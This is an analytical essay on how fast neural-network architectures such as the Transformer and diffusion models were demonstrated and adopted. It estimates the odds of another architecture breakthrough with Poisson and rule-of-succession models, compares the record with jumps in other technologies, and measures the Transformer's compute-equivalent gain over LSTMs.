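Translation researchers switched to the Transformer in about a year. *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the systems that 35 teams entered in the field's main annual contest. At least 23 teams used Transformers, alone or combined with other methods. Four used only older methods, and the descriptions of the other eight don't identify the architecture. Even if none of those eight used a Transformer, about two-thirds of the teams did, so 2018 is a reasonable adoption date for translation.

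Researchers adopted the Transformer for other kinds of language work almost immediately. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT, a Transformer that first learned to predict text and then received a little extra training for each task. It set records on nine of the twelve tasks OpenAI tried. In October Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, set records on eleven tasks. GPT-3, released in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and could often do a new task given a few examples in its input, with no extra training. GPT-3 made many outsiders notice the Transformer, but it came two years after translation researchers had switched.

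The Transformer took longer to spread to image recognition. Vaswani and colleagues had announced in 2017 that they planned to extend the design to images, audio and video. Another Google team introduced the Vision Transformer in October 2020. It cuts a picture into square patches and treats them like words. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after training on a private collection of about 300 million it matched or beat the best of them. Someone without access to a collection that large could have run a fair experiment in 2019 and concluded that attention was unsuited to images.

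### Diffusion as learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its designers have deliberately spoiled. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used a schedule of 1,000 steps, each of which adds a little random noise, until almost nothing of the original remains. Training doesn't have to go through the steps in order, because a formula gives the picture at any step t directly:

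$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the random noise, and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and has to work out which noise went in. Its training objective is to minimise the average squared error of that guess:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

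where ε_θ is the network's guess.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Around step 260, ᾱ is 0.5, so √ᾱ and √(1 − ᾱ) are both about 0.71. If the random noise is −0.4, the noisy pixel is 0.71 × 0.8 − 0.71 × 0.4, or 0.28. If the network predicts −0.3, its squared error for this pixel is 0.01. Training repeats this over many pictures, at randomly chosen steps.

To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, removes a small part of the noise the network estimates, adds a little fresh randomness and repeats. Each of the 1,000 steps requires a full run of the network, which made early diffusion models far slower than their rivals.

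### Five years in the shadow of GANs

Those rivals were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, one network generates images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. For the rest of the decade, GANs produced the sharpest artificial images.

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues published the core idea of diffusion in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), less than a year after the first GAN. They took the idea from physics, where diffusion describes how a drop of ink spreads through water until its shape is lost. They tested it on a spiral of points, simple binary sequences, handwritten digits, tiny colour photographs, and images of bark and dead leaves. The main attraction was mathematical, because a diffusion model could represent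 very complicated data and still give a usable estimate of how probable a picture was. Five years later, Ho and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that the method could make high-quality pictures.

Citations suggest that few researchers built on the original 2015 diffusion work at first. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, May 2021) reviews the method's history. It names one paper that directly followed up the original work in the four years after 2015, and seven from the eleven months after Ho and colleagues published. This short review isn't a full citation count, but the difference is large.

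Part of the progress on diffusion also happened under another name, score-based modelling. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon trained a network to estimate the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more like real data. Ho and colleagues showed in 2020 that a diffusion model set up in a certain way is equivalent to this method. An observer in 2019 who searched only for papers on diffusion would have missed the most encouraging result up to then.

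### How diffusion overtook GANs

Researchers compare image generators with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They run a large set of real pictures and a large set of generated ones through a standard image-recognition network, and the FID measures how much the statistics of the network's internal responses differ between the two sets. A lower score is better. The score reflects both the quality and the variety of the generated pictures, but two scores are comparable only if they use the same set of real pictures and the same procedure.

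| Date of diffusion result | Test | Diffusion or score-based model | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 25.32 | 21.7 (SNGAN) |
| June 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 3.26 (StyleGAN2 + ADA) |
| February 2021 | ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | 12.26 | 6.95 (BigGAN-deep) |
| May 2021 | ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | 4.59 | 6.95 (BigGAN-deep) |

The 2020 result was a narrow win on very small images, and a version of StyleGAN2 that used category labels still had a better FID, at 2.67. The improvement over 2019 was far larger than the lead over GANs, and much of it came from the training objective. The same network had an FID of 13.51 when Ho and colleagues trained it on the objective derived from theory, and 3.17 when they used the simplified objective given above.

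NeurIPS's 2020 reviewers were favourable towards *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* but did not treat it as a sign that diffusion would take over. The first reviewer credited the paper with validating an idea that had seemed intriguing. The meta-review described its algorithm as the same as Song and Ermon's, with different settings and a different network. It also noted a suspicion that the low FID might come from memorising the training pictures, and included a request for a score against pictures the model had not seen. The published paper gives that score as 5.24, still better than many systems' scores against their own training pictures. Song and Ermon's follow-up, *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models*, was under review at the same conference, and its meta-review records that every reviewer recommended accepting it.

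Diffusion clearly beat GANs in May 2021, on ImageNet pictures that were large and varied enough to be a serious test. Dhariwal and Nichol first improved the network by trying many changes one at a time, such as adding attention at more levels of detail. The improved network beat StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, with an FID of 1.90 compared with 2.35, but on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels it scored 10.94, still worse than the best GAN. They then added "classifier guidance", in which a separate image-recognition network steers each denoising step towards the desired category, and its ImageNet score fell to 4.59. That last step did not change the architecture, which strengthens the case for leaving diffusion out of a strict count.

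Speed was the best remaining argument for GANs. Dhariwal and Nichol acknowledged that their diffusion models were still slower, but with only 25 steps the models reached an FID of 5.44, which also beat the GAN. The images they generated covered more of the variety in the real data.

Adoption of diffusion came in 2022. OpenAI's first DALL-E, in January 2021, had used a Transformer to generate pictures piece by piece, but DALL-E 2 switched to diffusion in April 2022. Google's Imagen followed in May, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, in August. Not every new system used diffusion, since Google's Parti, announced in June, worked more like the first DALL-E. In August, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) listed uses of diffusion in image editing, image restoration and several other areas. Specialists had known since June 2020 that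 diffusion was a serious contender, and since May 2021 that it could beat the best GANs, but to the public, good image generators seemed to appear within a few months.

### Whether the delays really became shorter

The table uses translation for both the LSTM and attention, so that those two rows describe the same field.

| Design and field | Invention | Demonstration | Adoption | Years from invention to demonstration | Years from demonstration to adoption |
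|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, photographs | 1980 | 2012 | 2013 | 32 | 1 |
| LSTM, translation | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 | 17 | 2 |
| Attention, as the Transformer, translation | 2014 | 2017 | 2018 | 3 | 1 |
| Diffusion, image generation | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 | 6 | 1 |

The time from demonstration to adoption shows no clear trend. The time from invention to demonstration fell from an average of about 25 years for the two older designs to less than five for the two newer ones. But this could be chance, because if the four delays were assigned to the four designs at random, the two oldest designs would get the two longest delays one time in six.

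A more serious problem with the comparison is that an idea from 2014 can be on a list drawn up in 2026 only if it succeeded within twelve years, while an idea from 1980 had 46 years to succeed. Suppose that every successful idea takes between 1 and 40 years to be adopted, with each length equally likely, and that this never changes. Among the successes visible in 2026, the average delay would be about 20 years for ideas from 1980 and 15 for ideas from 1997, but only about 6 for ideas from 2014 and 2015. Delays would appear to have fallen by almost two-thirds. The observed fall, from an average of 26 years to 5.5, was larger, but two designs in each group are too few to conclude much from the difference. The neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory that it can read and write, appeared a month after Bahdanau's attention paper and has not displaced anything. If a descendant of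 it takes over some field in 2040, the successful ideas from 2014 will include one with a delay of 26 years.

The delays also depend on how far back someone looks for the core idea. Dating convolutional networks from the neocognitron applies a generous standard. By that standard, attention would date from about 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network that later work showed to be equivalent to a simplified form of it, and diffusion would date from the mathematics of score matching in 2005. The waits before demonstration would then be 32 years for convolutional networks, 25 for attention, 17 for the LSTM and 16 for diffusion. The waits would still decline, but the longest would be twice as long as the shortest instead of ten times as long.

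Even that decline partly reflects when the demonstrations happened. All four fall between 2012 and 2021, so the delay mostly measures how old each idea was when that decade began. The most likely reason for the clustering is the arrival of cheap graphics chips, though the lack of them had held back only convolutional networks, not attention. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. The two chips that trained AlexNet in 2012 could have supplied that in about 12 days at full speed, although the work would have had to be divided to fit their small memories. The three years between Bahdanau's paper and the Transformer were therefore spent mostly on finding the right design, not on waiting for hardware.

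On this reading, the delays shortened once, when the hardware arrived, and we have no reason to expect them to keep shrinking. A new architecture that runs well on existing chips could go from first publication to general use in about four years, as attention did, but one that needs a different kind of chip could still take decades.

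## Estimating how often breakthroughs arrive

Four architecture breakthroughs in the 15 years from 2012 to 2026 imply about a 56% chance of at least one more in the next three years. This estimate depends much more on which breakthroughs are counted, and over what period, than on the statistical formula. Counting only the Transformer lowers it to 24%, as does starting the period in 1980, while using a more generous list of breakthroughs raises it to 75% or more.

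### Writing the rule before the list

The rule for what counts as a breakthrough should come first, because anyone who starts with a list of famous designs can find a rule that fits it. Under one workable rule, a breakthrough is a new neural network design that takes the lead in image recognition, speech recognition, language tasks or image generation and keeps it for at least three years. Its date is the date the design was demonstrated.

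This rule gives four events: convolutional networks in 2012, the LSTM in 2013, the Transformer in 2017 and diffusion in 2021. The LSTM and diffusion are borderline. The LSTM led translation for only about two years before the Transformer replaced it, so it qualifies through speech recognition, where it lasted longer. Diffusion qualifies only under the looser reading of "architecture".

Even a rule written in advance can contain hindsight. Image generation is one of the four fields because it became important later, and few people would have chosen it in 2012. A forecaster in 1998 might have chosen document reading. Researchers can partly correct for this by taking the fields from a source that predates the window, such as the topics of a large conference, or by having two people apply the rule separately and comparing their counts.

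Economists who count radical innovations, the kind that open up new industries, have the same trouble. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reviews decades of this work and finds no obvious objective way to identify the innovations. Most researchers relied on expert opinion, and the dates are often disputed. One researcher merged several lists and counted an innovation more than once if it appeared on more than one list. Silverberg and a co-author also merged the lists but counted each innovation once, using its earliest date.

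### Fitting a rate to four events

The usual starting point is a Poisson model, in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate, λ, and one event doesn't affect the chance of another. The chance of no events in t years is then e^(−λt). If the rate were known to be 0.30 a year, the chance of at least one event in three years would be 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%.

Nobody knows the rate, so the calculation needs a prior, which is a spread of plausible rates held before looking at the count. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone with no other information. For a Poisson rate it is proportional to 1/√λ, and in practice it works like adding half an event to the count. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) gives the formulas that follow from it. After x events in n years, the average of the plausible rates is (x + ½)/n, and the chance of no events in the next m years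 is

$$P(\text{none})=\left(\frac{n}{n+m}\right)^{x+1/2}$$

For four events in 15 years and a three-year forecast, the steps are:

1. The average rate is 4.5 ÷ 15, or 0.30 a year, which is one breakthrough every 3.3 years.
2. The chance of none in three years is (15/18)^4.5, or 0.44.
3. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.44, or 56%.

This is slightly lower than 59% because the formula averages over all the rates that could have produced four events, and a rate below 0.30 reduces the three-year chance more than a rate equally far above 0.30 increases it.

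*Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) shows how to calculate a range for the rate from the same prior. The ends of the range come from a chi-square distribution with 2x + 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. With nine degrees of freedom, the values that cut off 2.5% at each end are 2.70 and 19.02. Dividing by 30 gives a 95% range of 0.09 to 0.63 breakthroughs a year, or between one every 11 years and one every 19 months. The chance of at least one breakthrough in three years would be 24% at the bottom of that range and 85% at the top. The range accounts only for chance variation in the number of breakthroughs, and assumes that the list and the window are correct.

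### How much the prior matters

Forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession instead, which gives the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that this goes wrong for events spread over time, because the answer depends on what counts as a trial. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes in the past decade. The rule gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade if a trial is a decade, but 11/21, or about 52%, if a trial is a year.

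Their replacement for Laplace's rule gives the same answer in any unit of time. If S events occurred in a fixed window of T years, the chance of no events in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). With the four breakthroughs, the chance of at least one in three years is 60%, compared with 62% for Laplace's rule applied year by year and 56% for the Jeffreys prior. These differences are too small to matter.

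The prior matters much more when there are no events to count. For example, the field had switched to the Transformer for language tasks by 2018, and nothing replaced it in the eight years from 2019 to 2026. The Jeffreys prior gives a 15% chance of a replacement in the next three years, while Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 27%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains why rules of this family tend to overestimate the chance of events that have never happened. Laplace's rule starts by giving the event a 50% chance in the first period. The essay recommends choosing a lower starting probability based on comparable cases or common sense. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their formula has a similar weakness when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

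### Where the window starts and ends

2012 is a questionable starting year because people date the deep learning era from AlexNet, a breakthrough of that year. A window chosen to open with a breakthrough is certain to contain at least one, so AlexNet provides no evidence about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil recommend excluding it. That leaves three events in 15 years, which lowers the average rate to 0.23 per year and the chance of at least one breakthrough in three years to 47%.

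The window could instead start in 1980, when Fukushima published the neocognitron. It is then 47 years long, the average rate is just under 0.10 a year, and the chance of at least one breakthrough in three years is 1 − (47/50)^4.5, or 24%. This avoids starting with a demonstration, but it requires a constant rate from 1980 to 2026, which is hard to believe. If each of the four demonstrations had been equally likely to fall in any of those years, the chance that all four would fall in the last 15 is (15/47)^4, or about 1%. That test is a little unfair, because the last 15 years were picked with the dates already known. The chance that all four would fall within some 15-year stretch is about 10%. The arrival of cheap graphics chips is also a good explanation for a higher recent rate. The long window is mainly useful for someone who thinks the 2010s were a one-off burst that came with those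 chips and that conditions have since returned to normal.

The end of the window causes an error in the other direction. Because of the three-year minimum, the years from 2024 to 2026 add time but cannot add an event. Without them, there are four events in 12 years, an average rate of 0.38 and a three-year chance of 63%. Correcting both errors, by dropping AlexNet and the three unfinished years, leaves three events in 12 years and a chance of 54%. The two errors in the simple estimate happen to nearly cancel with these numbers.

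### Designs near the edge of the list

At least four other designs have some claim to a place on the list:

- ResNet, from 2015, is the very deep convolutional network that introduced the residual connections used in most later designs, including the Transformer. It replaced older convolutional networks, though, and convolution itself kept the lead. Whether it counts depends on how different a design has to be before it is new.
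- GANs, from 2014, are difficult to exclude from a list that includes diffusion. They too are largely a method for training and using a network, and diffusion's claim to a breakthrough is that it took the lead from them.
- Mixture-of-experts models replace some large layers with many smaller ones, and a small extra network sends each word to only a few of them. Many leading language models now work this way, but they are still Transformers.
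- State-space models process a sequence step by step with a fixed-size memory, somewhat as an LSTM does, but in a form that trains quickly on modern chips. Some leading models combine them with attention. They have not taken over a major field on their own.

State-space models fail the displacement test and mixture-of-experts models probably do, so the most debatable omissions are ResNet and GANs. Adding both to the four events already counted gives six, and a 69% chance of another breakthrough within three years. Adding mixture-of-experts models as well raises the chance to 75%. A strict forecaster would instead remove diffusion from the original four, which leaves three events and a 47% chance.

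The list can also be too broad for the forecaster's purpose. Someone who works only on language models, for example, has little reason to care about image generators. The leading design for language changed twice in the window, to the LSTM and then to the Transformer, which gives a 37% chance of a change in three years. A forecaster interested only in advances as widely useful as the Transformer, which spread from translation to nearly everything else, has just one case to work from.

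| Estimate | Events | Years | Average rate per year | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four events, 2012 to 2026 | 4 | 15 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Only the Transformer | 1 | 15 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Four events since 1980 | 4 | 47 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Language tasks only | 2 | 15 | 0.17 | 37% |
| Opening event dropped | 3 | 15 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Opening event and unfinished years dropped | 3 | 12 | 0.29 | 54% |
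| ResNet, GANs and mixture of experts added | 7 | 15 | 0.50 | 75% |

For the original question, about any of the four fields, roughly 50% is a reasonable estimate, and anything from 25% to 75% is defensible. Quoting 56% without naming the list and the window gives a false impression of precision.

### Breakthroughs that depend on one another

The Poisson model also requires the events to be independent, and these four clearly weren't. All of them relied on the same cheap graphics chips. The Transformer grew out of an addition to recurrent networks, and diffusion models used convolutional networks with attention. One breakthrough can make the next more likely by supplying parts for it, or less likely if chip designers and programmers spend years optimising for the current leading architecture.

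Four events are too few to measure these effects, but the longer lists of radical innovations from economic history help somewhat. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s argued that such innovations come in clusters about fifty years apart, an idea they attributed to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Silverberg explains that the innovation record should be compared with a Poisson process, because random events also form clumps that look meaningful. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, made that comparison and found support only for the weakest form of clustering. The counts are overdispersed, meaning that busy and empty years are both more common than a Poisson process would produce. They found no sign of a regular cycle, or of one innovation setting off others.

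De Groot and Franses (2005), however, fitted a model to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 in *Cycles in basic innovations* and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. A model with five overlapping cycles can fit an uneven series fairly closely even if the cycles aren't real, and the data cover only about three and a half repetitions of the longest one. These cycles are therefore a poor basis for predicting when the next architectural breakthrough will arrive.

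If neural network breakthroughs also come in random bursts, the estimate should be lower and less certain. If the four events were really two bursts of two, each with its own cause, there would be only two independent events in 15 years, and the chance of another burst starting within three years would be 37% instead of 56%. But a burst would probably bring more than one new design, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for all of them.

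### A field that has grown sixteenfold

A constant rate per year seems odd in a field that has grown so quickly. A NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 1,676 attendees in 2012 and about 26,400 registrations in 2025. Paper submissions more than doubled from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

One way to allow for this is to measure the window in researcher-years instead of calendar years. Attendance is a rough proxy for the number of researchers, though the 2020 and 2021 meetings were online and had unusually high attendance for the time. If 2026 matched 2025, attendance over the 15 years would total about 189,000, and three more years at the same level would add 79,000. Using those figures in the formula in place of 15 and 3 gives a 79% chance of a breakthrough in the next three years, compared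 with 56% for calendar years.

The record doesn't fit a constant rate per researcher-year very well. All four demonstrations came by 2021, but more than half of the researcher-years came afterwards. At a constant rate per researcher-year, the chance of all four arriving by 2021 would be about 4%. However, a breakthrough from 2024 or later could not be on the list, and excluding those unfinished years removes most of this evidence. For 2012 to 2023, the chance is 28%, compared with 48% at a constant rate per calendar year. So the count slightly favours a constant yearly rate, which would mean that breakthroughs have taken more and more researchers.

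That could happen for several reasons. The easiest ideas may have gone first, and a new design now has to beat a Transformer that thousands of people have spent years improving. Much of the field's growth has also been in applications and training methods, which do not produce new architectures. AI systems that do research could change this by adding a lot of effort quickly. But a forecaster who believes that more effort brings proportionally more breakthroughs still has to explain why the count changed so little when attendance grew sixteenfold.

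Silverberg reports that the rate of radical innovations in the historical lists rose by only 0.5% to 1% a year. Attendance at NeurIPS rose by about 24% a year between 2012 and 2025. If architecture breakthroughs behaved like those older innovations, their rate would grow far too little over 15 years to notice in a list of four.

### Jumps in other technologies

Four events make a thin reference class, and one response is to look beyond machine learning. The largest attempt comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarises its investigation of 37 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest building, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. (The full results count 38.)

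The researchers measured each jump as they did AlexNet's, by how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines a jump as "large" if it was worth at least a century of progress, and as "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities. They included the first working telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Per unit of weight, chemical explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years, and early nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

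| Measure | Large, robust discontinuities |
|---|---|
| Share of trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average rate per trend | 0.1% a year |
| Share of new data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Share of an average trend's total progress | 14% |

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes the 32% as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, not an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching the web for graphs with abrupt changes. They worked on the cases for which they could find data and left around fifty suggestions unfinished.

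The sizes also depend heavily on the choice of trend line. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially, as the researchers normally assumed. But warships of the period fit a curve that rises faster than an exponential, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

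### An estimate from fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's histories of technology, whose editors had not been thinking about discontinuities. The list included aviation, nuclear power, condoms and roller coasters. Sempere read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. Nineteen had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps.

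Twelve in 50 is higher than many people would expect from a list not chosen for its jumps, but it rests on one person's quick judgements. The transistor, for example, is among the twelve because of the MOSFET, the type used in modern chips. Critics replied that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that the cost of computation kept falling at about the same rate when MOSFETs appeared. Sempere guessed that about a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up.

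Sempere's annual rate is clearly higher than Grace's. Among technologies with a big jump, excluding printing, the first jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That is about 1% a year, five times the 0.2% that Grace gives for trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity. The two figures measure slightly different things, since AI Impacts' trends often include centuries of slow progress before the Industrial Revolution. If only one technology in ten ever has such a jump, the rate for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year.

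One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that the two projects had measured different stages of the same selection process. AI Impacts started with technologies that someone already suspected of jumping, dropped the weak candidates and counted how many of the rest survived a careful check. Sempere estimated how many technologies would make good candidates in the first place. Eight cases appeared on both lists, and Sempere had rated seven of them plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven, all large and robust. Applying that success rate to the 24% gives about 10%, very close to Sempere's adjusted figure, but with only seven cases the rate could easily have been half or double.

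The researcher also noted that some of Sempere's categories were much broader than others. Robotics, for example, contains many technologies, so at least one of them is likely to have had a big jump even if jumps are rare. The rate for a single technology would then be much lower than the rate for a whole field. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories. This is some evidence against the objection, but it is not strong because there were only 50 cases.

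### Applying the wider record to neural networks

These reference classes cover different kinds of event, so their numbers should not be averaged. At 0.1% a year, the chance that a given trend will jump ahead by a century's worth of progress in the next three years is 0.3%. The count of architecture breakthroughs gives a 56% chance of a breakthrough over the same period. The two figures are compatible because a new design can displace the leading method in a field while being far less than a century ahead of the old trend. AlexNet did so when it was only three to six years ahead.

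The wider record provides little evidence of how often leading designs change. It is better evidence of how often a change brings an enormous jump, but even there it fits machine learning poorly. Measured by plain error rate, even a perfect program in the 2012 ImageNet contest would have been less than ten years ahead of the trend, below AI Impacts' threshold for even a moderate discontinuity. The threshold is also hard to reach when a trend is fast. If a measure improves threefold every year, a ten-year jump requires a 59,000-fold improvement. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in either of the AI trends it examined, image recognition and computer chess, but this is only weak evidence that AI progress is smooth in the sense that matters to planners.

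The older cases are more useful for showing how jumps happen. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Once they could, the record speed rose about fourfold in a single flight. Grace points out that the similar jump from intercontinental missiles was plausibly predictable, because anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have seen them approaching the threshold. A neural network design that trails the leader but is improving faster is in much the same position.

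Grace also found that 15 of the trends had changed speed sharply, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, after the first superconductor that worked above 90 kelvin, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern matches the faster progress that followed AlexNet.

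A critic of Sempere's post doubted that any of this is very useful. The critic argued that almost any development looks continuous to somebody if you search the archives enough, and that what matters is whether it overtook the plans of other large groups. Steady growth in the size of European ships did not help people in Japan who were not following it. This is a fair objection to measuring surprise by trend lines alone. A design can improve steadily for years in published papers and still catch a safety team unprepared if nobody on the team was reading them.

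## Measuring the size of an architectural gain

The measured advantage of a new architecture can depend heavily on how much compute goes into training. In small experiments, the Transformer needed about 1/8 of the compute that an LSTM needed to reach the same loss. At the compute that notable language models used in 2023, it may have needed only about 1/350 as much as an LSTM. Whether such an advantage counts as a sudden jump depends on the rate of progress people compare it with.

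### Comparing the compute needed for the same result

As a formula, the compute-equivalent gain is

$$G(L)=\frac{C_{\text{old}}(L)}{C_{\text{new}}(L)}$$

Here L is the chosen level of performance, usually a loss, and each C is the compute a given method needs to reach it. If an LSTM needed 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach some loss and a Transformer needed 10¹⁶, the gain would be 30, often written 30×. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a 30× gain corresponds to a much smaller improvement in loss. With a typical exponent of 0.08, thirty times the compute lowers the removable part of the loss by about 24%.

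The choice of accuracy level can change the answer a lot. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition has fallen. For 60% accuracy, it halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, the estimate is every 0.67 months, or about three weeks, which would mean a fall of more than 200,000-fold in a year. That estimate is unreliable because only the newest models came near 88%, leaving just a few recent points from which to estimate a trend.

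The measure also leaves out anything that saves time or money without saving arithmetic. FlashAttention, for example, reorders the attention calculation to suit a GPU's memory. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), adding it to a small language model cut training time from 484 minutes to 320, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.0, meaning no gain. A comparison in FLOP also ignores the benefit of the Transformer's parallel processing, so it probably understates how much cheaper the Transformer was to train.

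### Why the gain can grow with compute

If two architectures have scaling laws with different exponents, the gain changes with scale. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as

$$L_{\text{old}}=A\,C^{-a},\qquad L_{\text{new}}=B\,C^{-b}$$

To find the gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the new method's compute:

$$C_{\text{new}}=\left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/b} C_{\text{old}}^{\,a/b}$$

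Dividing the old method's compute by this gives

$$G=\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C_{\text{old}}^{\,1-a/b}$$

If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows without limit as compute increases. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the power is 1 − a/b = 0.2, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A design with a 5× gain when the old method uses 10¹⁶ FLOP would have a 79× gain when the old method uses 10²² FLOP.

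By the same formula, this design's gain would be less than one at scales below about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, so a researcher who could run only such small experiments would conclude that the design was worse than the old method.

C in the last formula is the old method's compute. Labs usually know the new method's compute instead, because they train with it. In terms of that compute, the power is b/a − 1, or 0.25, so each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by about 1.8. Suppose a lab adopts the new design, changes nothing else, and increases its compute 4.2-fold every year, roughly the historical rate for leading models. Its efficiency appears to improve by 43% a year relative to the old design, but doesn't change relative to the new one.

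*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too, however many new algorithms researchers invented.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct measurement of the Transformer's gain. The figures here are from its November 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

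They began with ablations, which are experiments that undo one improvement at a time and measure how much compute the change had been saving. Their starting point was a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights. Most of the savings were small:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A version of the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
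| Rotary position signals instead of fixed waves | 1.44× |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule of step sizes | Less than 1.05× |

Multiplying these gains together can overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by undoing four improvements at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a difference of 3.55×, but the measured difference was 1.33×. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the prediction was 21.7× and the measurement 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time would therefore exaggerate the value of each part.

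They then trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million weights on the same kind of web text. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. By the formula above, each tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

The Transformer's compute gain over the LSTM was 7.9× at around 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29× near the top of the LSTMs' range. Further along the fitted curves, it reaches about 77×, then 352× at 2023 compute. The curves for the retro and modern Transformers, however, had almost the same slope, so the improvements made to the Transformer after 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale, at least in the range tested.

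With the other improvements included, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360×. Because gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The logarithm of 352 is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360, so this one change of architecture accounts for 72% of the measured progress. Much of the rest came from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 finding that labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. That correction also matters more at large scale, but it changes how labs use compute rather than the architecture.

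### How reliable the extrapolation is

The revision roughly halved the headline figures, although the small-scale gain went up.

| | November 2025 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, small scale | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| LSTM to Transformer, 2023 compute | 725× | 352× |
| All measured progress, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Average yearly progress | 2.2× | 2.1× |

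The original version also gives an often-quoted total of 21,400× up to 2025. That total is not directly comparable with the 3,360× figure, which covers a shorter period.

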